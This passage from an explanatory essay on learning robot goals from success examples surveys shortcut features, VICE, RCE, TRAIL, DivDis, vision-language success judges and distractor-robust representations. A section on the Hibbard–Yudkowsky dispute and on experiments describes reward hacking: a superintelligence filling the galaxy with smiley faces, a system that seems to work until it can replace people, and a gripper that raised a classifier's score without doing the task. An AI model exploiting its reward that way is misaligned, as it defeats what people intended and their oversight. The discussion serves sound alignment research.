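where *p*_U(*s*) is how often the person visits the state, successful or not. Suppose the blinds in the person's kitchen are open 90% of the time whether or not the mug is on its coaster. Dividing by the person's own frequencies then gives 0.9/0.9 = 1 for open blinds and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for shut ones, so the blinds have no effect. VICE divides by the robot's frequencies instead. To use the person's, a system would need ordinary pictures of the same kitchen with the task *not* done, taken with the same habits. The recordings for *PAKT* come close to this, although their classifier lacks VICE's protection against new tricks.

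### Predicting success without a separate reward

Eysenbach and colleagues propose recursive classification of examples (RCE), which does not use a reward model. VICE trains a classifier to evaluate the current scene, and a reinforcement learning algorithm learns which actions lead to good scenes. RCE trains a single classifier *C*(*s*, *a*) to predict whether the robot will succeed *later* if it takes action *a* now. The policy chooses actions for which this prediction is high.

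Nobody labels the real outcomes, so the classifier learns from its own predictions one step ahead. Its target is 1 on the success examples. For an ordinary step in the robot's experience, the software takes the classifier's output *C* at the next step, computes *w* = *C*/(1 − *C*), and trains the current output towards *γw*/(1 + *γw*), where *γ* is a number slightly below 1, such as 0.99. If the output at the next step is 0.2, then *w* is 0.25 and the target for the current step is about 0.198. Predictions of success spread backwards from the examples and get slightly smaller with each step.

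In the idealized case, the ratio *C*/(1 − *C*) equals the probability of future success, with distant successes counting for less, and it satisfies

*C*/(1 − *C*) = (1 − *γ*) · *p*(*e*_t = 1 | *s*_t) + *γ* · E[the same ratio at the next step]

This has the form of the Bellman equation, the standard relation in reinforcement learning between the value of one step and the value of the next. The probability of success takes the place of the reward, although the algorithm never has to calculate this probability.

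Eysenbach and colleagues compared RCE with VICE and several other methods on seven simulated manipulation tasks, using 200 success examples for each. RCE did best on all seven, and it was the only method to make any progress on picking an object from a bin and on hammering a nail. It could learn to open a drawer from one example. These tasks all used measurements of the scene. When the tasks used images instead, RCE and every method they compared it with failed, although RCE did learn three simpler image tasks.

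In one of those simpler tasks, the robot generalized beyond the success examples. It learned to reach a red object whose size changed with every attempt, even though it couldn't alter the size and so could never reproduce any of the examples.

The way they produced the examples also matters. In the examples for pushing a puck, the puck was near its goal and the gripper was touching it. In those for opening a drawer, the gripper was touching the handle. A person who wants the drawer open probably doesn't care where the gripper is, so every example includes an incidental detail. That detail may even have helped, because it indicates where the robot should start. In the examples for clearing an object off a table, the gripper was placed at random, which removes both the hint and the unwanted requirement. The evaluation measured only what happened to the object, so it didn't penalize a robot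 for holding on to the drawer handle.

*Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples* gives the robot such hints through auxiliary tasks, each with its own success examples, which the robot practises alongside the main task. The main task's examples then don't have to show the robot how to begin.

RCE has the same problem with the blinds. It has to assume some *p*_U(*s*), and it uses the frequencies in the robot's own stored experience. If the blinds are open in half of that experience and in 90% of the examples, open scenes appear 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 times as common among successes as in general, and shut scenes only 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 times. RCE would then rate open blinds as nine times as likely to mean success. Because it maximizes predicted success instead of matching the examples, it would favor opening the blinds every time, not just 90% of the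 time. (This too is a derivation.) The preference weakens if the robot keeps adding new experience, because open blinds become more common in that experience too.

Eysenbach and colleagues also consider a robot that assumes nothing about the person's habits and prepares for the worst case. They prove that the best policy then minimizes the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of mismatch between the robot's states and the success examples. In the blinds example, the robot again copies the person's habits and leaves the blinds open 90% of the time, because a robot that never shuts the blinds risks failing if the few photographs with shut blinds were the ones that mattered.

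A small experiment with RCE shows the same tendency. A simulated agent on a flat surface had success examples in two places. When RCE learned from a fixed set of evenly spread experience, the agent went straight to the nearer place. When it kept collecting new experience with its current policy, frequent visits to one place lowered the classifier's predictions there, and the final policy visited both. But someone who marked two acceptable places for a mug would normally be satisfied with either one.

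## Success classifiers that rely on the wrong feature

VICE trains its classifier to distinguish a person's success examples from the robot's own attempts, and the classifier can use any feature that separates the two sets. Suppose someone photographs 100 successes in the afternoon with the blinds open, then records 100 failures in the evening with the blinds shut. A classifier can label all 200 pictures correctly using only the blinds, without locating the mug. Machine-learning researchers use the term *shortcut* for a feature that predicts the label in the training data even though the label doesn't depend on it.

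### Why held-out accuracy can miss a shortcut

The standard check is to hold out some pictures, train on the rest, and measure accuracy on the held-out ones. This catches a classifier that has memorized individual photographs, but one that relies on the blinds still scores 100%, because the held-out successes come from the same afternoon as the training successes and the held-out failures from the same evening as the training failures.

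In the essay *Magical Categories*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, retells a well-known story about a classifier that learned the wrong feature. In the story, researchers trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 50 of empty forest, and it then classified another 100 photographs perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests it did no better than chance. The researchers' tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found an original source, so the story may not be true.

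Medicine has better-documented cases. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had made around suspicious ones. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) describes chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already have a drain to treat it. A classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who are the ones who need the diagnosis.

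The ink marks carry information from the doctor's examination that the picture may lack, so using them can raise held-out accuracy. The most accurate classifier may therefore be one that wrongly relies on the marks. In the blinds example, though, a classifier that looked at the mug would be exactly as accurate as one that looked at the blinds, so training doesn't favor either one. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many predictors that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data.

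To test how much such predictors differ, 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, were trained identically except for the random seed. On the usual test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. On average, two copies disagreed on 16% of the ordinary images and 51% of the images in ObjectNet, a test set that shows familiar objects in varied settings.

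A designer could therefore train the same success classifier twice and get two versions that have the same held-out score but treat the blinds differently.

A few exceptions in the data would help. If 5 of the 100 successes had the blinds shut, a held-out set of 20 successes and 20 failures would contain one of them on average. The blinds classifier would then score about 97.5% instead of 100%, but a designer might easily ignore the difference.

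D'Amour and colleagues recommend *stress tests*, which probe for a specific behaviour the classifier should have. One kind changes one thing about an input and checks how the output responds. For the mug, this would mean comparing the outputs for two pictures of the same scene, one with the blinds open and one with them shut. This test is easy to run, but it requires someone to have already thought that the blinds might matter.

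### A dark gripper and two extra blocks

In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) deliberately put irrelevant features into a robot's training. They started from generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which works much like VICE but uses frames from full demonstrations as its positive examples. A person steered a simulated robot arm through each task 100 times, and a discriminator learned to tell single frames of those demonstrations from frames of the robot's attempts.

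The basic task was to lift a red block. In one variant, the gripper was a different colour in the demonstrations than in the robot's attempts. In another, two extra blocks lay on the table, in positions that varied between attempts. Both changes lowered GAIL's performance. The extra blocks made almost no difference to a robot that copied the demonstrator's actions, so they hadn't made lifting itself much harder.

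The discriminator had memorized where the blocks started in all 100 demonstrations. GAIL did much better when Żołna and colleagues started the robot's attempts from those same block positions, because the discriminator could no longer use the positions to tell attempts from demonstrations. They also recorded 25 new demonstrations. The discriminator's output approached 1 on the demonstrations it had trained on but stayed below 0.5 on the new ones, so it classified a person's successful lifts as the robot's attempts.

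Held-out examples exposed the shortcut here because the block positions differed between demonstrations. They would not have exposed reliance on the gripper's colour, which was the same in every demonstration.

Limiting the discriminator's overall flexibility doesn't solve this, because the discriminator has to detect block positions in the image to determine whether the red block is in the air. Making it worse at detecting them also makes the reward less useful.

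Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning (TRAIL) instead adds a constraint to the discriminator's training. It collects the first 10 frames of each demonstration and each robot attempt. No progress has been made on the task by then, so any differences between the two groups of frames should be irrelevant to it. The discriminator trains as usual, but whenever it classifies at least half of these early frames correctly, training also pushes it to misclassify them. This pushes it to stop using features such as the gripper's colour and the starting positions, without anyone having to list them as irrelevant.

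The table gives the best average reward in the first 12 hours of training. The maximum is 200, with one point for each step in which the task is solved.

| Task | Random image distortions | GAIL | TRAIL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lift the block | Yes | about 165 | about 155 |
| Lift the block | No | about 115 | about 165 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | Yes | about 30 | about 180 |
| Lift it with two extra blocks present | No | about 5 | about 10 |

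The distortions are random changes to brightness, contrast, cropping and so on. With the extra blocks present, neither the constraint nor the distortions were enough alone. Both methods in the table also end an attempt once it starts to look successful, which keeps the robot's real successes from accumulating among the failures.

Żołna and colleagues also tested what happens when the discriminator exploits a shortcut perfectly, by giving the robot a reward of 1 for every demonstration frame and 0 for every frame of its own. On plain lifting, the robot scored about half as much as TRAIL, presumably because the demonstrations were in its training data. With the extra blocks, it learned nothing. *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance* (2023) similarly warns that spurious features can lead a policy to states that don't correspond to meaningful behaviour.

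Early frames can only reveal details that are present from the start. If the demonstrator always finishes with the arm parked on the left, the constraint doesn't stop the classifier from relying on the arm's position. A set of success photographs has no early frames, so the person would have to take extra pictures of the same kitchen with the mug off its coaster. Those pictures would also help stop VICE from rewarding open blinds.

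### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiling faces

The same problem came up much earlier in a dispute about AI *alignment*, the task of making AI systems pursue what people intend. In 2001, computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a way to give superintelligent machines good motives. Engineers would build simpler machines that learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then hard-wire the result into more intelligent machines as the source of reward. In effect, engineers would train a success classifier once, using expressions of happiness as the success examples.

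Yudkowsky objected that such a classifier might also accept a tiny picture of a smiling face. A sufficiently powerful machine could then fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces, which are much easier to produce than happy people. In an earlier version of the objection, which Hibbard (2003) quotes in *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, the machine makes "tiny little micromachined mannequins". Yudkowsky added in that version that the system would appear to work until it had the power to replace people.

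In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) answers that even simple neural networks can learn to distinguish tiny smiley faces from human faces. He also finds the scenario contradictory because it requires a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a person.

In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky replies that telling two pictures apart is easy, but deciding whether both count as smiles is a different problem. Suppose the training data contain three smiles, labelled positive, and some frowns, cats, a boat and a car, labelled negative. These labels fit both a concept that includes microscopic smiley faces and one that excludes them, so the examples don't determine which is right, as with the million readings of the mug photograph. Hibbard is correct that a network could learn the distinction, but someone would first have to think of tiny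 faces and supply examples of them labelled negative.

The objection assumes that the classifier's training examples don't cover the tiny faces, that its inductive bias happens to extend "smile" to them, and that it doesn't change after the engineers install it. Hibbard rejects the second assumption. He expects that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, automatic recognition of human expressions will be better than ours.

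The agent must be able to produce scenes that nobody saw during training, and it must pursue the classifier's output rather than what the engineers meant by it. It could know that a smiley face isn't a happy person and still make smiley faces because they earn the reward. This isn't a contradiction if the classifier and the agent are separate systems, as they are when engineers hard-wire a classifier they trained earlier. Hibbard's objection is stronger against a design in which the agent's own improving understanding of happiness determines its reward.

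Yudkowsky also argues that a perfect smile classifier wouldn't be enough, because a machine could surgically force people to smile. The classifier would be applying its concept correctly in that case, not relying on a shortcut. The mistake is in the choice of examples, since people can smile without being happy.

Experiments with a simulated robot provide modest evidence for one part of this argument, that an agent will find a classifier's errors. In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated gripper to arrange a rope, using a learned classifier as the reward. In most of the tasks where the gripper did badly, it had raised the classifier's score without making the right shape. But this is little evidence about whether anyone would give a superintelligent machine a fixed classifier, and VICE already retrains its classifier.

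### Asking about the scenes the robot reaches

A person can also correct the classifier by judging some of the robot's results. In Singh and colleagues' method, the person sees a camera image at regular intervals and labels it as a success or a failure. Their real robot received 25 labels for the mug task, 50 for draping the cloth and 75 for shelving the book. These labels covered between 0.2% and 0.4% of the images collected for each task, over 90 minutes to four hours of practice.

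The software always asks about the image with the highest predicted probability of success since its last question. A more common rule is to ask about the image on which the classifier is least certain, but Singh and colleagues found that this worked poorly. They need a classifier without false positives for the robot to exploit, even if it makes other errors, and only images with high scores can be false positives.

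| Task | Questions only | VICE only | VICE with questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mug onto coaster | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| Cloth over box | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Book onto shelf | 0% | 60% | 100% |

When Singh and colleagues combine the questions with VICE, a "yes" adds the image to the success examples, but a "no" changes nothing, because VICE already treats everything the robot does as failure. On the mug task, the whole difference between VICE with and without the questions therefore came from at most 25 new success examples.

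The new examples show the robot's own successes, under the current lighting and with its arm wherever the push left it. Adding them would make the classifier rely less on features specific to the original photographs, but the experiment didn't test which features the classifier used.

Choosing the highest-scoring images for a person to judge can leave a classifier's mistake uncorrected. Suppose the classifier wrongly requires open blinds, and the robot sometimes succeeds with them open and sometimes with them shut. The successes with open blinds score higher, so the software shows those to the person, who keeps answering "yes" and never gets a chance to correct the mistake. But if the blinds stay shut between two questions, the highest-scoring image must show them shut, and a "yes" helps remove the requirement.

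### Learning from earlier tasks what usually matters

Success in household tasks often depends on where objects are relative to each other, and seldom on the robot arm's pose. Xie and colleagues train a classifier on many earlier tasks so that it learns this kind of prior and needs only five success examples for a new task.

One remedy is *meta-learning*, which trains a network to learn from small sets of examples. In each round, the software picks an earlier task, adjusts the network's weights slightly to fit a few successes from it, and tests the adjusted network on other successes and failures from the same task. The software then changes the network's starting weights so that the same small adjustment would have given better answers on the test. A network that treats the robot arm's pose as part of the goal fails when the test pictures show the arm somewhere else, so training over many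 tasks produces starting weights from which the network tends not to make that mistake.

To arrange objects with a real robot arm, Xie and colleagues used 122 training tasks, such as "this object to the left of that one", each with about 25 examples of success and 45 of failure. They put the arm in a random position in every picture and added unrelated objects to about a third of the pictures. Failures were needed only for these training tasks, so a person who later sets a new task supplies only successes.

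They compared the method with two measures of distance to the nearest of the five examples, one computed on pixels and the other on an autoencoder's codes.

| Test | Pixel distance | Code distance | Few-shot classifier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simulated rope, median error over 30 shapes | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.27 |
| Navigating to an object in a 3D game | 33% success | 44% success | 78% success |

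A reward computed from the rope's true position gave a median error of 0.16, so the classifier closed most of the gap. The game test had 45 attempts on nine tasks, with target objects that had appeared in training. On the real arm, all the objects were new. The classifier again did better than the two distances, but it failed most often because of unfamiliar distractors in the scene. Xie and colleagues suggest training with a wider range of distractors.

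The prior also comes from people's decisions about the training tasks. For the rope, the software varied the colour and the position on the table across the success examples in each training task, which taught the network that only shape matters. A person who wants the *red* rope in a circle would have trouble conveying this with five pictures of a red rope, because the network has learned to ignore colour.

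### Training classifiers to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, keeps several interpretations of the examples instead of one. It trains a network with two or more *heads*, which share most of the network but make separate predictions. Each head has to fit the labelled examples, and the heads have to disagree on a second, unlabelled set of pictures. These pictures should resemble the scenes where the classifier will be used.

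Suppose the unlabelled pictures show every combination of mug on or off the coaster and blinds open or shut, equally often. If one head classifies by the mug and the other by the blinds, they agree on half of the pictures. Their *mutual information*, which measures how much one head's output helps to predict the other's, is then zero. Two heads that both classify by the mug have a mutual information of one bit, whether they agree on every picture or disagree on every picture. DivDis therefore pushes the heads towards different features by minimizing their mutual information instead of maximizing their disagreement.

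The software then shows a person the pictures on which the heads' predictions differ most, and keeps the head whose predictions match the most of the person's labels. If a picture shows the mug on the floor and the blinds open, one label is enough to reject the blinds head.

The main test used Waterbirds, a set of pictures of water birds and land birds. Lee and colleagues arranged the labelled examples so that every water bird appeared over water and every land bird over land. They measured accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4% with two heads and 16 extra labels. An ordinary pair of separately trained networks reached 34.8%, and using labels to pick the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%. Both networks had evidently learned to rely on the background, so choosing between them helped little. With four labels, DivDis outperformed two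 methods that used 128 labels to adjust a single classifier.

It did less well on a version of CelebA, a dataset of face photographs, in which the shortcut was strong but had exceptions. Its accuracy on the worst group was 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for a competing method. However, the competing method needed labels for the irrelevant attribute to tune its settings, and without them its accuracy fell to 40.6%.

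A person may not need to label new pictures. In one test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and a heat map showed which half each head was using. Anyone who knows that the vehicle is the relevant half can choose the right head from a single map. A user could similarly be shown one map that highlights the mug and another that highlights the blinds.

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on classification rather than on robots. A harder ambiguity remains for robots, because a head that requires both the mug on the coaster and open blinds also fits all the examples. Only a success with the blinds shut would distinguish it from a head that requires just the mug on the coaster, and a robot that hasn't learned the task yet produces no such successes. With only two heads, neither may capture the intended goal when many details appear together, as they do in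 photographs from one afternoon.

### Vision-language models as judges

Many recent systems ask a vision-language model whether the robot succeeded, giving it a written instruction and a recording of the attempt, instead of training a classifier for each task. The instruction supplies some of what success photographs leave out, and a model trained on a wide variety of images may have learned that background details, such as window blinds, rarely affect whether a task involving a mug succeeded.

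Published scores vary widely. *RoboJev* (Chen, 2026) reports 95.2% *balanced accuracy*, the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures, on 268 held-out attempts by the same model of robot. Guessing would give 50%. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 other detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 independent sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 77%, and no detector exceeded 60% on assembly tasks in which success depends on whether parts touch. *FailBench* didn't test the strongest models available at the time, so these figures aren't an upper limit for vision-language models.

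For a reward, the most important number is the *false-positive rate*, the share of failures that the detector accepts as successes. *Guardian* (2025), which introduces a detector trained on robot failures, gives enough detail to work it out. (It reports a false-positive rate of 9%, but this refers to successes that the detector flags as failures.) The detector caught 76% of failed attempts, so it accepted the other 24%. The rate depends heavily on what went wrong:

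| Type of failure | Failures accepted as success |
| --- | --- |
| No progress | 4% |
| Imprecise grasp or push | 11% |
| Gripper did not close | 14% |
| Wrong object | 15% |
| Right object, wrong final state or place | 39% |

The last row covers the mug that ends up beside its coaster. If a robot succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and a detector accepts 91% of successes and 24% of failures, about 70% of the attempts the detector accepts are failures. At a 50% success rate, the share falls to about 21%.

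Navasardyan and colleagues found that detectors tend to output "success" when the evidence is ambiguous, and that more reasoning didn't fix this. The best detector's balanced accuracy of 77% means its error rates on successes and failures average 23%. If it also favors "success", it accepts more than 23% of failures on average.

*FailBench* also offers indirect evidence on pretraining. *Guardian*'s detector has a balanced accuracy of about 84% on its own test sets but 63% across the benchmark's sources. All five specialized detectors that allow the comparison did worse than the general-purpose models they were built from. We would expect this if the extra training taught them shortcuts specific to one laboratory's recordings. Navasardyan and colleagues point out that many failure datasets contain deliberately constructed failures, and that a detector can score well by recognizing traces of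 the construction. But specialized training could also damage a model in other ways, and the benchmark doesn't vary incidental details while keeping the outcome the same.

Cropping the recordings to the region that determines the outcome improved the best detector by a little over two points. Cropping would remove the blinds from the picture, but it would also make the mug larger, so we can't tell which change helped.

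The seed experiments by D'Amour and colleagues test the effect of pretraining more directly, although on ordinary image classification. They compared ResNet-50 with a larger network pretrained on 300 million images. The larger network's accuracy was 52% on ObjectNet, compared with 26% for ResNet-50, and 56% on pixelated images, compared with 20%. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. Despite the higher accuracy, 30 copies of the larger network that differed only in their final training varied far more on some corrupted images than on ordinary ones. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 1.9 points on images with altered contrast and 0.1 on ordinary images. Two success detectors built from the same pretrained model could likewise agree on every held-out recording but respond differently when someone shuts the blinds.

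## Distractors, and what learned representations can ignore

A policy that takes a goal image as input faces much the same problem, even if it doesn't use a success classifier. For each difference between the current view and the goal image, the policy either acts to remove it or leaves it alone. Distractors add more of these differences.

### Extra objects on the counter

Sundaresan and colleagues measured the effect on a real robot working at a counter with drawers. They trained three policies on the same set of about 80,000 recordings of a person steering the robot by remote control. The first policy follows written instructions. The second takes a goal image, which during training was the last frame of each recording. The third, RT-Sketch, takes a line drawing of the finished scene. Drawing 80,000 sketches by hand was impractical, so the researchers drew 500 and used them, along with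 an existing collection of drawings, to train a network that turns photographs into sketches.

The distractor test used 15 tasks of the form "move X near Y", with 5 to 9 objects added to each scene. The table compares the results with those for the original scenes. The error is the distance in pixels between the object's final position and its position in the goal image. "Excessive retrying" means that the robot kept grasping and placing objects to line them up with the goal, which sometimes knocked things off the table or undid its progress.

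| Scene | Error, goal image | Error, sketch | Excessive retrying, goal image | Excessive retrying, sketch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No added objects | 3.89 | 3.49 | 33% | 6% |
| 5 to 9 added objects | 7.95 | 4.78 | 67% | 13% |

Adding distractors doubled the goal-image policy's error and raised the sketch policy's by a little over a third. With distractors present, the goal-image policy retried excessively in 10 of 15 attempts and the sketch policy in 2. If both were equally prone to retrying, a gap that large would occur less than 1% of the time. The errors probably understate how poorly the policies performed, because an annotator measured them in the frame that best matched the goal. A robot that placed an object well and then knocked it away could still get a low error.

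In one attempt, the goal-image policy picked up a blue drink can when the task was to move a blue bag of chips. It also often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. Even without distractors, it retried excessively in an average of 22% of attempts across six skills, compared with 5% for sketches and 1% for written instructions. Sundaresan and colleagues conclude that the policy focuses too much on pixel-level detail and tries to match the goal image exactly, which means the goal is overspecified.

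The retrying fits that explanation, but the distractor test can't confirm it. As the researchers point out, the added objects also made the scenes unlike those in the training data, and an unfamiliar scene can disrupt a policy whatever form its goal takes. RT-Sketch was also trained with a random mixture of line sketches, coloured sketches, edge-detected images and unaltered goal images, while the goal-image policy was trained only with photographs. Some of RT-Sketch's robustness may come from this variety. Testing it with ordinary photographs as goals in the cluttered scenes would help to separate the explanations.

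The two policies may also have learned to respond differently to objects missing from the goal image. The researchers added the distractors after setting up the original scenes, so the goal images presumably didn't show them. In the training photographs, an object that was visible earlier but absent from the goal image had usually been moved away or hidden. Sketches can omit things for other reasons. The researchers left the robot's arm out of their 500 drawings, so the generated sketches probably lacked it too, even when the arm was in view. RT-Sketch would therefore have trained on goals that omitted something without requiring its removal.

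Sketches also have weaknesses. When the task was to stand a can or bottle upright, both the sketch policy and the goal-image policy tended to move it to the right place without turning it upright. The language policy stood it up but had the highest average error, at 7.84 pixels, compared with 5.08 for sketches and 4.18 for goal images. This is because the error compares only the positions of objects' centres, and an instruction to place a can upright doesn't specify a position.

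The main results also depend on sketches that a person traced over a camera image. With freehand sketches and no added objects, the average error for moving one object near another was 7.21 pixels over five attempts, almost as large as the goal-image policy's error when objects were added.

A separate test compared sketches with written instructions in 15 scenes where language specified the goal poorly. The language policy's error was 8.03 pixels and it retried excessively in 40% of attempts, compared with 4.45 pixels and 13% for sketches. Some of the instructions were ambiguous, such as "move apple near orange" in a scene with several oranges. Others, such as "move left apple near orange", were clear to a person but used phrasing that the policy hadn't encountered in training. The result therefore doesn't separate the effect of ambiguity from that of unfamiliar phrasing. The test also didn't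 include the goal-image policy, so it doesn't show that sketches work better than photographs in these cases.

### Two clicks instead of a photograph

*Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (Bui, Gao and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of the goal image. A robot arm pushes blocks across a table. A person selects one of three kinds of task and clicks two points on the camera image. To move a block, they click the block and its destination. To group two blocks, they click both. To separate a block from a cluster, they click the block, then a point that sets the push direction.

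The researchers compared this policy with one that receives a goal image instead. A person made each goal image by first performing the task with the robot and saving the final view. The success rates come from 20 attempts in the simplest scene for each task and 10 attempts in the others.

| Task | Objects on the table | Clicks | Goal image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Move a block | 1 | 85% | 60% |
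| Move a block | 3 | 70% | 40% |
| Move a block | 5 | 50% | 30% |
| Group two blocks | 2 | 70% | 60% |
| Group two blocks | 3 | 70% | 40% |
| Group two blocks | 5 | 70% | 40% |
| Separate a block | 3, in one cluster | 65% | 30% |
| Separate a block | 6, in two clusters | 50% | 40% |

With three objects on the table, moving and grouping succeeded in 70% of attempts when the goal was given by clicks and in 40% when it was given as an image. The training recordings for both tasks included scenes with three objects, so unfamiliar clutter is a less likely explanation here than in the sketch experiment.

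However, much of the gap existed without any distractors. When the task was to move a block, clicks led by 25 points with one object on the table and by 30 points with three. For grouping, the lead grew from 10 points to 30, but for separating a block it shrank from 35 to 10. A single attempt in the cluttered scenes is worth 10 points, so the study gives fairly good evidence that clicks worked better than goal images, but only weak evidence that distractors do more harm to goal images. Some of the advantage may also come from selecting the kind of task, which gives the policy information it would otherwise have to infer from the picture.

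Bui and colleagues suspect that the goal images cause the problem in cluttered scenes. A person pushing a block into place for the photograph can easily bump its neighbours. The goal image then shows a neighbouring block two centimetres from where it started, and the policy has no information showing that this was an accident. It may try to move the neighbour and neglect the intended block.

They didn't test this hypothesis, but someone could easily do so by putting the neighbouring blocks back exactly where they started before taking the goal photograph. If accidental shifts are the cause, the success rate should rise. The hypothesis is plausible because it only requires the policy to reproduce what the picture shows. If it is right, staging a goal image can add incidental details to those already in the room.

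### A television as a goal

Distractors can also waste an agent's practice before a person has given it any goal. RIG's robot practises with goals it imagines, and other agents choose goals from images they have seen. These agents usually favour images that look new, so that they learn to reach a wide range of scenes. A distractor that keeps looking new can then dominate the training, which researchers call the *noisy TV problem*.

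Kovač, Laversanne-Finot and Oudeyer (2020), in *GRIMGEP*, built a simulated environment with three rooms and 14 objects. It has a television that the agent can turn on, but the agent can't choose what it shows. The screen displays a random picture out of 50,000, and at each step there is a 10% chance that another random picture replaces it. An agent that sets itself the goal of seeing one particular picture has to wait about 500,000 steps on average.

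CountBased, one of the two goal-choosing methods tested, shrinks each view to a 3 by 3 grid with 64 possible colours per cell. It favours goal images whose grids have rarely come up before. The view of a still room soon becomes familiar, but the television keeps producing new grids. Over all of training, 80% of the goals CountBased chose showed the television switched on.

The researchers then scored the agent on 20 goal images, none of which showed the television. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the objects in the agent's final view match those in the goal image. CountBased scored 0.15. It had done better earlier in training, but while it pursued impossible goals, it forgot some of what it had learned.

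GRIMGEP is an addition to such methods that directs practice to goals on which the agent's performance is changing. It sorts the images into clusters and records how well the agent reaches the goals in each one. It then computes the *absolute learning progress* of a cluster:

progress = | average of the older results − average of the newer results |

If the results for a cluster are 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6, the first two average 0.25 and the last two average 0.55, so the progress is 0.3. If the results for television pictures stay at 0.1, the progress is 0. The agent mostly practises in clusters with high progress, and it still favours novel images within the chosen cluster. Because the formula ignores the sign of the change, a skill that the agent is losing also gets more practice.

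With this addition, the share of CountBased's goals that showed the television fell from 80% to 10%, and its score rose from 0.15 to 0.48. A second method, Skewfit, scored 0.33 and 0.37 in two settings, and GRIMGEP raised these scores to 0.52 and 0.54.

Learning progress is only part of the reason the agent chose fewer television goals. The agent also chose fewer when the software picked clusters at random, although it then rarely explored far from its starting point. The clusters come from a network that other researchers had trained to detect everyday objects, so GRIMGEP relies on some outside knowledge about which images belong together.

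Learning progress shows only what the agent can learn. If the television had a remote control with numbered channels, the agent could learn to bring up a particular picture. Its progress would be high while it learned, so GRIMGEP would make it practise changing channels, even if its owner only wanted it to find the office. Kovač and colleagues acknowledge that their approach doesn't consider human preferences.

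### Grouping tasks by how they unfold

Other methods try to build an embedding that leaves distractors out. The methods described here learn what the robot's actions do from the robot's experience. A designer could instead use a general-purpose embedding from a pretrained vision network, but such a network is trained without data on the effects of the robot's actions.

One approach starts from *bisimulation*, a way of grouping states that are interchangeable for a task. Two states belong to the same group if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each group. If a robot is rewarded for putting a mug on a coaster, two kitchens that differ only in their wallpaper belong to the same group, because the wallpaper affects neither the reward nor what happens to the mug.

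This definition assumes a single, fixed reward. In Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, the groups consist of pairs instead, each made up of a current state *s* and a goal *g*. Two pairs are equivalent if every action meets two conditions:

- It earns the same reward in both pairs.
- It has the same probability of leading to each group of equivalent pairs.

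The reward is 1 if the action leads to exactly *g*, and 0 otherwise. Closing a red drawer and closing an otherwise identical green drawer are equivalent under this definition, because the same movements succeed in both cases.

The definition handles the blinds less well than it might seem to. If they are open in both the current view and the goal image, the task is equivalent to the same task with the blinds shut in both. But suppose they are open now and shut in the goal image, and the robot can't move them. No action can then produce the goal exactly, so the reward is always 0 and the task isn't equivalent to either of the others. The strict definition therefore ignores the blinds only when they already match. (This is a consequence of the exact-match reward, and a trained network may be more forgiving.)

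Exact equivalence is rare in practice, so Hansen-Estruch and colleagues train a network to embed each pair in such a way that the distance between two pairs is approximately

*d* = |difference in reward now| + γ · *d* one step later

where γ is slightly below 1. To keep the calculation manageable, they consider only the actions that the current policy would take, not every possible action.

This simplification can remove too much. If nothing is random and the policy always reaches its goal, the distance depends only on when each task earns its reward, so pressing a button and closing a drawer have a distance of 0 if each takes 20 steps. The researchers list this dependence on the number of steps as a limitation. In their illustrations, the network still grouped tasks sensibly, and neighbouring pairs showed the same kind of task with different drawer colours and background objects. The distance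 formula alone doesn't explain this, so the way the network generalizes between similar images probably contributes.

A second network, ψ, embeds single images. The researchers train it so that ψ(*g*) − ψ(*s*) matches the embedding of the pair, a subtraction similar to the one in ZeST. A person can then specify a task with pictures from a different scene. If they show a drawer before and after it was closed, the system adds the difference between their embeddings to the embedding of the robot's own view, which gives a goal with the robot's drawer closed.

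They tested the method on a simulated arm with drawers and a button. The drawers varied in position, colour and orientation, and each scene contained up to four distractor objects. In the harder versions, a real video played in the background. The table gives average success rates over five training runs. "Analogy" means the goal came from a different scene.

| Embedding | Drawer | Drawer, video | Drawers and button | Drawers and button, video | Analogy | Analogy, video |
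| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goal-conditioned bisimulation | 53% | 45% | 44% | 32% | 40% | 30% |
| Variational autoencoder | 46% | 26% | 52% | 12% | 28% | 11% |
| None (raw pixels) | 48% | 26% | 12% | 14% | 13% | 12% |

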